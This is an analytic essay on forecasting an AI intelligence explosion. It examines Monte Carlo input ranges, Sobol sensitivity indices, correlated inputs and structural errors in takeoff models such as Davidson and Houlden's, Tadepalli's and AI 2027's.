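To see how much of this depends on AI improving itself, suppose that software progress speeds up once, by the initial speed-up, and then stays at that pace, with no feedback and no limits. Making three years of progress in one year then requires a speed-up of 6, because software has to make up for compute that no longer grows, and making ten years of progress in one year requires 20. Making the same amounts of progress in four months requires speed-ups of 18 and 60.

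For a log-uniform range from 2 to 32, the chance that the speed-up exceeds x is log(32/x) / log(16).

| | 3 years in one year | 3 years in four months | 10 years in one year | 10 years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 56% | 41% | 17% | 12% |
| Constant speed-up, no feedback | 60% | 21% | 17% | 0% |

The shares of runs with rapid progress over one year are almost the same without the feedback. But the feedback nearly doubles the share with three years of progress in four months, and no run reaches ten years of progress in four months without it. So the most widely quoted result, that 56% of runs have three years of progress in one year, mostly reflects the range Davidson and Houlden chose for the initial speed-up.

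Individual runs still depend heavily on the feedback. The next table varies only r, with the initial speed-up fixed at 8, the limits at 11 years and p at 0.3.

| Path after the initial speed-up | Progress in the fastest four months | Progress in the fastest year |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.6 | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| No feedback | 1.3 years | 4.0 years |
| r = 1.2 | 1.7 years | 4.4 years |
| r = 2.4 | 9.4 years | 10.3 years |

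With an r of 0.6, progress slows enough that the run misses the three-year mark, which it would have passed at a constant pace. With an r of 2.4, the feedback more than doubles the year's progress, nearly all of which happens within four months. In the full simulation, about as many runs fall below the three-year mark because of a low r as rise above it because of a high r.

The share of runs that make ten years of progress in one year is 17% both in the full simulation and at a constant pace, but this match is more of a coincidence. At a constant pace, only runs with an initial speed-up of at least 20 get that far, and only 60% of those have limits more than ten years away, so enforcing the limits would cut the share to about 10%. In the full simulation, most of the runs that get that far have a high r and distant limits, and their initial speed-up can be moderate.

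Finnveden tested this with the online version of the model, changing one assumption at a time:

- With no upper limit on software, about 60% of runs made ten years of progress in a year, roughly the share in which r starts above 1.
- With r set to its maximum of 3.6, the share was again about 60%, which is how often the limits are more than ten years away.
- With r constant until software reached its limits, the share was 33%, close to 0.6 × 0.6.

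The model's gradual decline in r therefore lowers the share from 33% to 17%. Davidson and Houlden say returns might instead worsen much sooner, for instance if further progress needs huge experiments, or stay high until software is within one order of magnitude of its limits.

### Conclusions that follow from the ranges

Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but will not be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. Their simulation rules out 30 years of progress in one year whatever the inputs, because software can improve by at most 16 years of progress in any run. They acknowledge that 30 years of progress would take gains of 30 orders of magnitude, but the evidence against such gains is only as good as the guesses behind the 16-year limit.

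After Finnveden's comments, Davidson reran the model with the upper limit raised by 6 orders of magnitude. The shares of runs with three years of progress hardly changed. The shares with ten years of progress rose by about 10 percentage points from around 15%, and the share with more than 15 years of progress in four months rose from almost none to about 10%. Evidence about the limits therefore matters most to people who worry about the most extreme jumps.

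The shape of a distribution can matter as much as its endpoints. The next table again leaves out the feedback and the limits, and changes only the distribution of the initial speed-up. The log-normal distribution is bell-shaped on a log scale and has no upper bound. The distribution in the last row is centred on the economic model's estimate of 15.

| Distribution of the initial speed-up | 3 years in one year | 3 years in four months | 10 years in one year | 10 years in four months |
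|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 2 to 32 | 60% | 21% | 17% | 0% |
| Uniform, 2 to 32 | 87% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Log-normal, 90% between 2 and 32 | 63% | 17% | 14% | 1% |
| Log-uniform, 3.75 to 60 | 83% | 43% | 40% | 0% |

The first two rows cover the same range, but the uniform distribution puts half of its probability above 17, while the log-uniform puts only 23% there. Log-uniform seems the better choice for a multiplier, since nobody has reason to think that a value from 17 to 32 is as likely as one from 2 to 17. The choice also matters for r, which has a 58% chance of being above 1 if its distribution is log-uniform between 0.4 and 3.6, and an 81% chance if it is uniform over that range.

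In the log-normal row, where the distribution has no hard upper bound, ten years in four months becomes possible, though rare, and the other shares change little. Analysts who mainly care about rare, extreme outcomes should therefore be careful with distributions that stop abruptly. A hard bound makes more sense where something prevents larger values, as physical limits would at some point.

Drawing inputs from a distribution can also produce extremely long waits for an explosion. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of Chan and colleagues' model in which improvements arrive at random times. An explosion takes longer the closer λ − β is to zero. The paper shows that if values just above zero are possible, the chance of waiting longer than a time t shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, and the average wait is infinite even though an explosion is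 certain.

A simplified calculation without the random timing shows why. At Chan and colleagues' central difference of 0.39, software becomes infinitely good after about 17 months. (This is slightly earlier than the 19 months from adding up whole doublings, because growth already speeds up during the first doubling.) If the difference can instead take any value from 0 to 0.78 with equal probability, half of the draws still reach that point within 17 months, but 7% take more than ten years and 0.7% more than a century. If the lowest value were 0.1 instead of 0, no draw would take longer than five and a half years, and the average would be under 20 months. The median would barely change, so it is a much safer summary here than the average.

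### Inputs that vary together

Davidson and Houlden draw each input independently, but some inputs depend on the same parameters. In their notation, p is λ multiplied by labour's share of research, and r is p divided by β. A higher λ should therefore raise both r and p. If they had drawn λ and β separately and calculated r and p from them, high values of r and p would have occurred together more often.

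They defend their choice by pointing out that the evidence is mostly about r. Suppose past data show that r is 2. If p then turns out to be higher than expected, β must be higher too, or r would no longer match the data. This is a good argument for drawing r and p independently. They also doubt that a more sophisticated method would change the main results much.

The argument doesn't cover the initial speed-up. In the economic model that gave 15, both the speed-up and p depend on how much research relies on labour instead of compute. If λ stays at 0.6 and labour's share varies enough to move p across its whole range, the initial speed-up rises from about 4 when p is 0.15 to about 230 when p is 0.6. If compute is a severe bottleneck, the initial speed-up and p should both be low, and r probably should be too. Independent draws often combine a low value of one input with a high value of another,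 which tends to produce middling results. Drawing the inputs so that they vary together would probably produce more runs in which progress fades quickly and more runs with extreme jumps.

Finnveden's simplified account shows how large this effect could be. Suppose ten years of progress in one year requires two conditions, each of which holds in 60% of draws. Both hold in 36% of draws if they are independent, 60% if they always occur together, and 20% if they coincide as rarely as possible.

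The range for the limits also depends on how the two stages are assumed to be related. Davidson and Houlden added the two stages' low ends together and their high ends together, then treated every total in between as equally likely. If the stages were independent and each uniformly distributed, very high totals would be less likely, because they require high values in both stages. The chance of a total above 15 orders of magnitude would fall from 10% to 2%.

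Dependence doesn't always make much difference. One of Tadepalli's two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration holds in 56% of draws and the other in 85%. Both hold in 49% of draws, close to the 48% expected if the conditions were independent.

### Why a share of runs is not a probability

A share such as 56% has a small random error, because another set of draws would give a slightly different result. With 1,000 runs, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, and with 100,000 runs it would be less than 0.2. More runs don't improve the input ranges, so a simulation can give a very precise share even if they are guesses.

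The share also applies only to the scenario in the model. Davidson and Houlden assume that a company has already automated its research completely and never pauses to understand new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks. Someone who thinks there is only an even chance of this scenario would halve the share to 28%, then add the chance of a jump in other scenarios. The model also assumes that compute stays fixed, which lowers the share. In the comments, Davidson estimated that growing compute might add half a year to one year of progress each year.

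Davidson and Houlden's simulation also leaves out luck. Once it has drawn its inputs, the path is fixed, but real breakthroughs come at unpredictable times, and measuring the inputs better could not remove that uncertainty. In Li and colleagues' model with Chan and colleagues' central values, if each new idea doubles the quality of software, the explosion comes after 19 months on average, with a standard deviation of seven months. If each idea improves quality by only 10%, the standard deviation is a little over two months.

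Another simulation can give a very different share for the same event, which is the clearest reason for caution. AI 2027 also used a Monte Carlo simulation, but based it on guesses about how long people would take to get from one AI milestone to the next without AI's help, and how much AI would shorten each step. By Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, its median forecast amounts to ten years of progress in 13 months. Half of AI 2027's runs are at least that fast, compared with about a fifth of Davidson and Houlden's.

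## Measuring which input drives the uncertainty

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain a forecast is, but not which input contributes most to the uncertainty. To find out which input most needs better data, analysts can divide the *variance* of the results, a measure of how spread out they are, among the inputs. For a yes-or-no result, variance equals p × (1 − p), where p is the share of runs that end in yes, so it is largest when half the runs do.

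### The Sobol index

The standard method comes from the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, shows how to calculate an input's share of the variance from nothing more than runs of the model. The *first-order Sobol index* of an input X is

S = 1 − (average variance left once X is known) / (total variance)

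If the index is 0.45, learning X exactly would remove 45% of the variance on average. Some values of X may remove all uncertainty about the result, while others may increase it.

The *total index* is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except X.

The two indices differ when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a jump needs two independent conditions, each with an even chance of holding. A quarter of the runs end in a jump, so the variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the analyst learns that the first condition fails, no variance remains. If it holds, a jump has an even chance and the variance is 1/4. The average remaining variance is 1/8, so the first-order index is 1 − (1/8)/(3/16), or one third. The second condition has the same index. The last third of the variance comes from the *interaction* between the conditions, which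 the analyst can't remove by learning only one of them. The total index includes this interaction, so it is two thirds for each condition.

Changing one input at a time can miss such interactions, but most modellers still work that way. *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of modelling papers from 2014 that included a sensitivity analysis. Only 4% of those papers varied all the inputs together.

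To estimate a first-order index, the analyst runs the model in pairs. Both runs use the same value of X, but the second uses new random values for everything else. If X largely determines the result, the two runs will usually agree, and the index is the correlation between them. For a total index, the analyst keeps all the other inputs and redraws only X. The more often this changes the result, the higher the total index.

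Analysts can reuse many of these runs. They make two independent tables of random inputs, A and B. For each input, they then copy A and replace that input's column with the one from B. Each copy shares one input with B and all the others with A, so analysts can use its runs to estimate both indices. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) gives the total as p + 2 runs per row for a model with p inputs, or eight for a model with six.

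### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli used a method from *Variance based sensitivity analysis of model output* (2010) to find what drives the uncertainty about a software intelligence explosion. The underlying model holds compute and the number of human researchers fixed.

Most earlier models add up all research labour into a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it means that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The new model instead divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much useful work AI gets from a unit of compute on those tasks. Writing better code with the same compute counts as a gain in efficiency.

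An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but people still do the rest at human speed. With AI on 90% of the tasks and Tadepalli's central value for how easily tasks replace each other, research output could never exceed about 370 times what the people would produce alone. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. A lab with 100 people and chips that can do the work of 1,000 could never get more than 1,100 researchers' worth of output, however many tasks its AI learned.

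Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns to research effort, and both must be above 1:

efficiency returns = (growth of efficiency) / (growth of research effort)

capability returns = (rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is higher, the tasks that still need people slow research less, so capability doesn't have to improve as fast. The lower of the two returns determines whether progress keeps accelerating.

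### From task length to automation

Nobody has published a list of which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the human share from METR's time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, so the human share is the share of all working hours spent on tasks longer than the horizon.

To calculate how this share shrinks, Tadepalli assumes that the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k) for large T. Data on how long METR's tasks take people give a k of 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or 60%, of the work that people still do. If people do half of the work now, they will do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

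AI's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, partly because labs used more compute. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. If compute were fixed, a doubling would take about 285 days, so AI would automate 60% of the remaining human work roughly every nine months.

The model has six uncertain inputs.

| Input | Central value | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency progress | 2.5× a year | 1.5× to 7.5× | Log-normal |
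| Growth of research staff | 2.4× a year | 1.9× to 3.2× | Log-uniform |
| Growth of the time horizon | 6.9× a year | 4.8× to 10.6× | Log-normal |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | Uniform |
| k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Log-uniform |
| σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Uniform |

The returns use continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of the annual factors. Efficiency grows at a rate of 0.92 and research staff at 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. The central estimate of the capability returns is 3.45.

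### What 200,000 draws show

Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. The 95% interval was 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns. Both intervals include 1, so neither condition is certain to hold.

| | Capability returns above 1 | Capability returns below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns above 1 | 49% | 7% |
| Efficiency returns below 1 | 37% | 7% |

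The median capability return across the draws is 2.01, well below the central estimate of 3.45. This is because the central values of k and σ both lie about three quarters of the way up their ranges, so most draws of each fall below its central value.

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Tadepalli considers this result more robust than the 49% figure, partly because both returns are divided by the growth of research effort, which cancels out when they are compared. An error in the growth estimate could change whether an explosion happens but not which condition is harder to meet.

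The first-order indices measure how much each input contributes to the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens.

| Input | First-order index |
|---|---|
| Efficiency progress | 0.45 |
| Growth of research staff | 0.11 |
| k | 0.02 |
| σ | 0.02 |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.01 |
| Growth of the time horizon | 0.00 |
| All except efficiency progress, learned together | 0.24 |

Efficiency progress alone accounts for 0.45 and the other five inputs together for 0.24. The remaining 0.31 comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs, which gives efficiency progress a total index of 0.76. About two thirds of the interaction is with research staff growth. Efficiency that improves 2.5-fold a year is enough to meet the condition if staff grows 2.4-fold, but not if staff grows 2.6-fold.

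An input's importance is easier to picture as forecasting accuracy than as a share of variance. With no information, a forecaster guessing whether a random draw ends in an explosion would be right about half of the time. Knowing the growth of research staff would raise that to about 65%, knowing all five inputs other than efficiency progress to about 70%, and knowing only efficiency progress to about 80%.

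None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress ended in an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. If efficiency improves less than 1.9-fold a year, it doesn't keep up with research staff anywhere in the range. If it improves more than 3.2-fold, it always keeps up, and only the capability condition can prevent an explosion. Two of the four estimates that Tadepalli combined lie between those rates, where whether efficiency keeps up depends on the other inputs. A third is just above 3.2-fold, and the fourth is far below 1.9-fold.

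### How much the ranking depends on the ranges

An input can have a high index because the model is sensitive to it or because the analyst gave it a wide range. Hart and Gremaud point out that analysts usually choose these ranges from limited data, so the indices are uncertain too. They propose a check that shifts probability within each input's distribution in the direction that changes an index most. The check reweights the existing model runs, so it needs no new ones.

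A simpler check is to repeat the calculation with different ranges. The figures below are approximate, except for those in the first row.

| Change to Tadepalli's ranges | Draws with an explosion | Index of efficiency progress | Index of staff growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Each draw uses one of the four efficiency estimates | 50% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Half as much uncertainty about efficiency progress | 54% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
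| Staff growth could be as low as 23% a year | 80% | 0.16 | 0.38 |

The second row corrects a weakness in how Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency progress. Tadepalli set the width of the range by averaging the estimates' margins of error, which ignores how much the estimates disagree. The lowest estimate, 9% a year, is far below the bottom of the range. In the second row, each draw picks one estimate using Tadepalli's weights, then applies that estimate's own error. This makes efficiency progress an even more important source of uncertainty.

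The third row shows the effect of better data if the central estimate stayed the same. Halving the uncertainty about efficiency would make staff growth a slightly larger source of uncertainty than efficiency progress. The ranking therefore applies only to the first round of new measurements, and a funder should recalculate it before paying for a second.

The last row is a more serious challenge. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI labs, but also reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. With that figure, the central estimate of the efficiency returns would be 4.4 instead of 1.07. Extending the range for staff growth down to 23% raises the share of draws with an explosion to 80% and makes staff growth by far the most important input.

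Lab staff may be the better measure for recent progress at the frontier. But three of the four efficiency estimates cover roughly a decade from 2012, while the staff figures start in late 2022, after ChatGPT set off a hiring boom. If research effort grew more slowly during most of that decade, dividing by the recent growth rate makes the efficiency returns look too low. Tadepalli acknowledges the mismatch but doesn't widen the range to allow for it.

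The method also assumes that the inputs are independent. Tadepalli samples them separately because they come from unrelated data. But if software is improving faster than expected, efficiency progress and software's share of horizon growth are probably both higher, so new data on one would also be evidence about the other.

### Why the capability inputs score so low

The four inputs that affect only capability have indices of 0.02 or less, although the data behind them are poor. The estimate of k comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the lengths of the rest.

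The time horizon is also hard to measure for the best models. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the test. The growth rate also depends on the period measured, as METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Tadepalli's range of 107 to 161 days excludes both the longest and the shortest of these.

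Extending the range to cover all three would raise the index for horizon growth to only about 0.01. The capability condition holds in 85% of draws, so changing one of its inputs rarely changes the outcome. Moving k from its central value to the bottom of its range lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4, and so does moving σ to zero. Only both changes together bring the returns below 1, to about 0.5.

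The index of 0.02 for σ in Tadepalli's model is not evidence that Whitfill and Wu's σ is unimportant. Tadepalli's σ describes how well AI labour on some tasks can make up for human labour on others. Whitfill and Wu's σ describes how well research labour can replace compute for experiments, which Tadepalli's model leaves out entirely.

A rough calculation shows how much this omission could matter. Suppose a third condition for an explosion is that a shortage of experiment compute doesn't prevent it, and that this condition has an even chance of holding, independent of the other two. The share of draws with an explosion falls to about 25%. Experiment compute then has an index of 0.32, while the index for efficiency progress falls to 0.15. Efficiency progress has the higher index only if the third condition has a better than two-thirds chance of holding. That much confidence is hard to justify,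 since Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates of σ support opposite conclusions.

Tadepalli notes two other limits of the model. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only a gain in efficiency on that task, so it can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. It also assumes that people keep some share of the tasks at every level of technology, so it doesn't apply once AI does all of the research.

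### Which measurements to fund

Tadepalli concludes that better data on efficiency progress at the frontier would help most in judging whether an explosion is plausible. The most heavily weighted estimate relies on the prices of open-weight models and covers only a few benchmarks. The leading labs could measure efficiency progress directly by recording how much compute each new model needs to do the same research tasks equally well. They could publish only the ratio of compute needed by one model to that needed by the next, which would reveal less about their systems.

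Efficiency data would be much more useful together with data on research effort from the same labs and years. Learning both inputs would remove about 77% of the variance in Tadepalli's model, while their separate indices add up to only 56%. Staff data are also cheap to collect, since every lab knows how many researchers it employs. Sobol indices don't reflect cost, so a funder might reasonably start with an input that has a lower index. But headcounts can't show how much the rest of the field contributes to progress, and knowing that could change the ranking.

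Measuring efficiency progress very precisely may not be worthwhile. With the central value for staff growth, returns reach the threshold of 1 when efficiency improves 2.36-fold a year, which is close to the central estimate of 2.51-fold. Returns slightly above and slightly below 1 lead to almost the same pace for years, so it would be more useful to find out whether the true rate is closer to 1.5-fold or to 4-fold. The indices can't reflect this, because they treat returns of 1.01 and 2.5 as the same result.

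Creating longer tasks to measure the time horizon looks less urgent for this purpose. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded task set as nearly saturated, so measuring stronger models requires new tasks that take people much longer. Such tasks matter more for forecasts of when AI will automate coding, because those forecasts depend directly on the time horizon.

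Experiments on how much progress labs lose when they have less compute deserve funding, even though no index in Tadepalli's table supports them. A variance-based analysis can rank only the inputs in its model. Experiment compute is not among the six inputs in this one, but the calculation above suggests that it could matter more than any of them.

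## When the model itself may be wrong

When analysts vary the inputs to a model, they leave its equations unchanged. If an equation is wrong, every run repeats the error, so thousands of runs can give similar results that are all wrong. Doubt about the equations is called *structural uncertainty*. Structural errors include leaving out an input, such as experiment compute, and extending the wrong curve beyond the data.

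Analysts can look for such errors with a *backtest*, in which they run the model on past conditions and check the results against what happened. They can also build a rival model with different equations and see whether it leads to the same conclusion. Backtests are of limited use here because nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, and very different equations can fit the years before one about equally well.

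### The growth curve in AI 2027

The scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, came with a simulation of when AI would do an AI company's coding far faster and more cheaply than people. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and a similar probability to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

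A critic with a background in computational physics worked out what the second curve implies. The time it takes to complete n doublings is

t = (T/α) × (1 − (1 − α)^n)

where T is the first doubling time and α is the reduction per doubling, here 0.1. However large n becomes, t never exceeds T/α, which is 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within 45 months, whatever its starting value and however long a horizon full coding automation requires.

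The table shows that the starting value matters little. It uses the requirement of ten years of work, or about 20,000 hours, chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. It leaves out the simulation's other adjustments, such as faster research.

| Starting horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

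Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the result by more than 13 years on one curve and by eight months on the other. When a reader made the same change in the full simulation, the most likely date stayed in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, probably because many runs used steady doubling.

On the faster curve, the forecast depends mainly on α, which the original simulation set to 10% in every run. An α of 5% would lengthen the 37 months in the table to 51, and an α of 15% would shorten them to 28. If the forecasters had varied only the starting horizon, the forecast would hardly have changed and would have looked robust, because the curve had already determined the result.

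Past data were not enough to determine which curve was right. The next table compares the faster curve with one that doubles every seven months, the rate METR had measured since 2019. Both curves are at 15 minutes when the forecast starts.

| Curve | Five years earlier | Three years earlier | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 2.4 seconds | 25 seconds | 9 hours |
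| Each doubling 10% faster | 3.4 seconds | 19 seconds | 5 working years |

The curves differ by less than a factor of 1.5 at both past dates but by a factor of about 1,100 three years into the forecast. Faster recent progress is only weak evidence for the second curve, because the doubling time could also have dropped once and then stayed constant.

The forecasters' main argument for the curve was that AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must eventually become infinite. Ord agrees that an infinite horizon would not be absurd, since it would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. Such an AI could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. But the argument doesn't establish when the horizon will become infinite, or that each doubling until then will be 10% faster than the last.

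### The revised forecast

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, though not the critic's broader views on method, and released an updated model in June 2025 that treated α as uncertain. In December the forecasters replaced the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the new model's estimate for full coding automation was about three to five years later than the old one's. Most of the change came from better modeling of how AI speeds up research before it has fully automated coding, and less came from new evidence about AI progress.

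The model's structure had therefore caused an error of several years, which resampling the inputs could not have revealed. The forecasts still shifted under the new structure, and by spring 2026 new estimates of the inputs had moved the forecasters' medians more than a year earlier again.

Lifland also adjusts for errors that nobody has found yet. The 2025 simulation gave a median of December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030, which later looked closer to the truth. Lifland moved the new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages, and moved its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. These adjustments are guesses, but making none would mean assuming the model has no important errors.

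Lifland adjusted the estimated speed of the transition from automated coding to superintelligence in the other direction. The model gave a 43% chance that the transition would take less than three years, and Lifland raised this to 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and chip production. Unknown errors seemed more likely to make the true transition slower than the model's, but Lifland thought the known omissions mattered more.

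Older forecasts show how hard it is to judge a model's structure from its track record. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, compared computers with the brain and predicted human-level AI in 2010, then changed the date to 2040. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model also gave 2040 at first, but gives a date about ten years earlier with newer data. Analysts can't tell from a missed date alone whether Davidson's equations or the original inputs were wrong.

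Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks. With its median inputs, *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of automation and the economy, gives a date of 2034 for human-level AI, close to the date from the updated Full Takeoff Model. But both models base the compute that AI needs on the human brain and assume that more effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, so an error in either assumption would make both dates wrong. A more independent method, extrapolating AI companies' revenue to $100 trillion a year, gives the end of 2031. But it assumes that revenue keeps growing fourfold a year, from about $20 billion until it is about as large as the world economy.

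### A ceiling on useful researchers

Changing the structure can also change whether an explosion happens at all. The standard equation assumes that a lab can always speed up research by adding researchers, even if each one helps less than the last. Trammell replaces the number of researchers with

effective research input = min(R, P)

where R is the research input available and P is the most that the lab can usefully divide, coordinate and recombine. P rises as labs develop better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents or simulators that let them run tests at the same time.

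A simple version shows how this changes the threshold for r, the returns to research effort. On fixed chips, R grows in proportion to software efficiency. Suppose that P grows by only p% for each 1% improvement in software, with p below 1. Once P is the scarcer of the two, progress keeps accelerating only if

r × p > 1

If r is 1.39, as Chan and colleagues' central values imply, p has to be above 0.72. With Forethought's r of 1.2, p has to be above 0.83.

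Past data provide almost no evidence about p. Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers and equipment has usually limited research, so R was smaller than P and the standard equation fitted well. It would have fitted just as well if P had been about to become the limit. The historical evidence can therefore count more strongly against an explosion on fixed chips than for one. If software has improved more slowly than research input has grown, neither model predicts an explosion. If it has improved faster, the standard model predicts one, but Trammell's might not.

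Automation could also raise P by a large amount all at once, because copies of an AI system are easier to coordinate than people. The growth of P would then matter only after the lab had used up the room this increase created, perhaps after a large jump.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment that tested how much AI agents gain from spending more on a single research problem. The agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results came from a single run, and they don't show whether progress stopped because of a limit on coordination or a shortage of easy ideas. To find out, Trammell suggests giving the same problem to increasingly large groups of agents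 for a fixed time and recording when they start to duplicate each other's work.

### The time between rounds

Most models of an explosion use continuous equations, in which each improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice a lab has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the *generation time*. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the generation times, capability can become infinite in a finite time only if both of these hold:

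- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total.
- The gains from successive rounds add up without limit.

The size of each gain has little effect on whether capability becomes infinite in a finite time. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and capability grows without limit in that time even if every round adds the same amount. If every round takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and capability stays finite however much each round adds. Capability also stays finite if rounds shorten too slowly, because rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, add up to an unlimited total time.

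Nobody expects infinite capability, but the same choice of model structure also changes forecasts over ordinary periods. The table uses Chan and colleagues' central values, under which software initially doubles about every 4.5 months, and adds a delay. A better version replaces the AI doing the research only at the end of each round.

| Time between rounds | Software efficiency after 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months |
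|---|---|---|---|
| None (continuous) | 26× | Infinite | Infinite |
| One month | 12× | 220× | 5 million× |
| Three months | 6× | 28× | 270× |

All three rows have the same r, λ and β, so a study that varied only those inputs would not show the difference between them. Three-month rounds reduce the gain after a year by three quarters and change the result at 18 months from infinite to 28-fold, though progress still accelerates in every row.

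Some loops are much shorter than three months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, whereas developing a new pretraining method takes months and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements quickly if the slower ones make no progress. Growth will probably speed up as machines replace people, settle at a fast but steady rate once the loops can't get any shorter, and finally level off near some limit.

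Early measurements on this path can't establish where it leads. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but if the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, capability would never become infinite in a finite time. Returns can also rise or fall later. Ord therefore considers a measured return above 1 to be limited evidence for an explosion. A path without an explosion could still be dangerous. If AI simply made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

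### When better chips join the loop

The ceiling and the delay both make a jump less likely or slower. Adding hardware improvement to the model makes acceleration more likely, because AI can also design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research fields that help each other and an economy that puts some of its extra output into more research.

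The model's general condition for explosive growth uses a table of numbers called a matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which one input, such as software, accumulates faster when another, such as chip quality, rises by 1%. The condition is met if the matrix's largest *eigenvalue*, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1.

With only software and hardware, and without the economic loop, the condition can be written more simply. Suppose AI does all software research and a share φ of hardware research. Growth explodes if

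r for software + φ × r for hardware > 1

If r for software is 0.8, progress from software alone fades. In Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model, r for hardware was about 5. With that value, automating only 5% of hardware research adds 0.25 and brings the total to 1.05, just enough for an explosion.

In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that growth became infinite within six years if AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The six-year figure comes from equations with no minimum generation time. Labs have to wait for factories to make each new kind of chip, so Ord's objection applies even more strongly to hardware than to software.

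Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough probabilities that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The chance for all three must be at least 80%, since they can only reinforce each other. But the loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest. An analyst who adds the hardware loops should therefore become more confident that progress will accelerate, but not equally confident that capability will jump within months.

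### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid guessing how automated research will work. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. If software alone closes the loop, it requires

(returns to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of software on capability) > 1

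Each term is the percentage by which one quantity rises when the one before it in the loop rises by 1%. For the first term, they estimate that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives returns of 1. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling effective training compute adds about 4.5 points. Those 4.5 points would have to at least double research effort, so each point would have to add about 15%.

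They then estimate how much each point now adds to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to a 9% gain per point. Staff would have had to become about ten times as productive to reach the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

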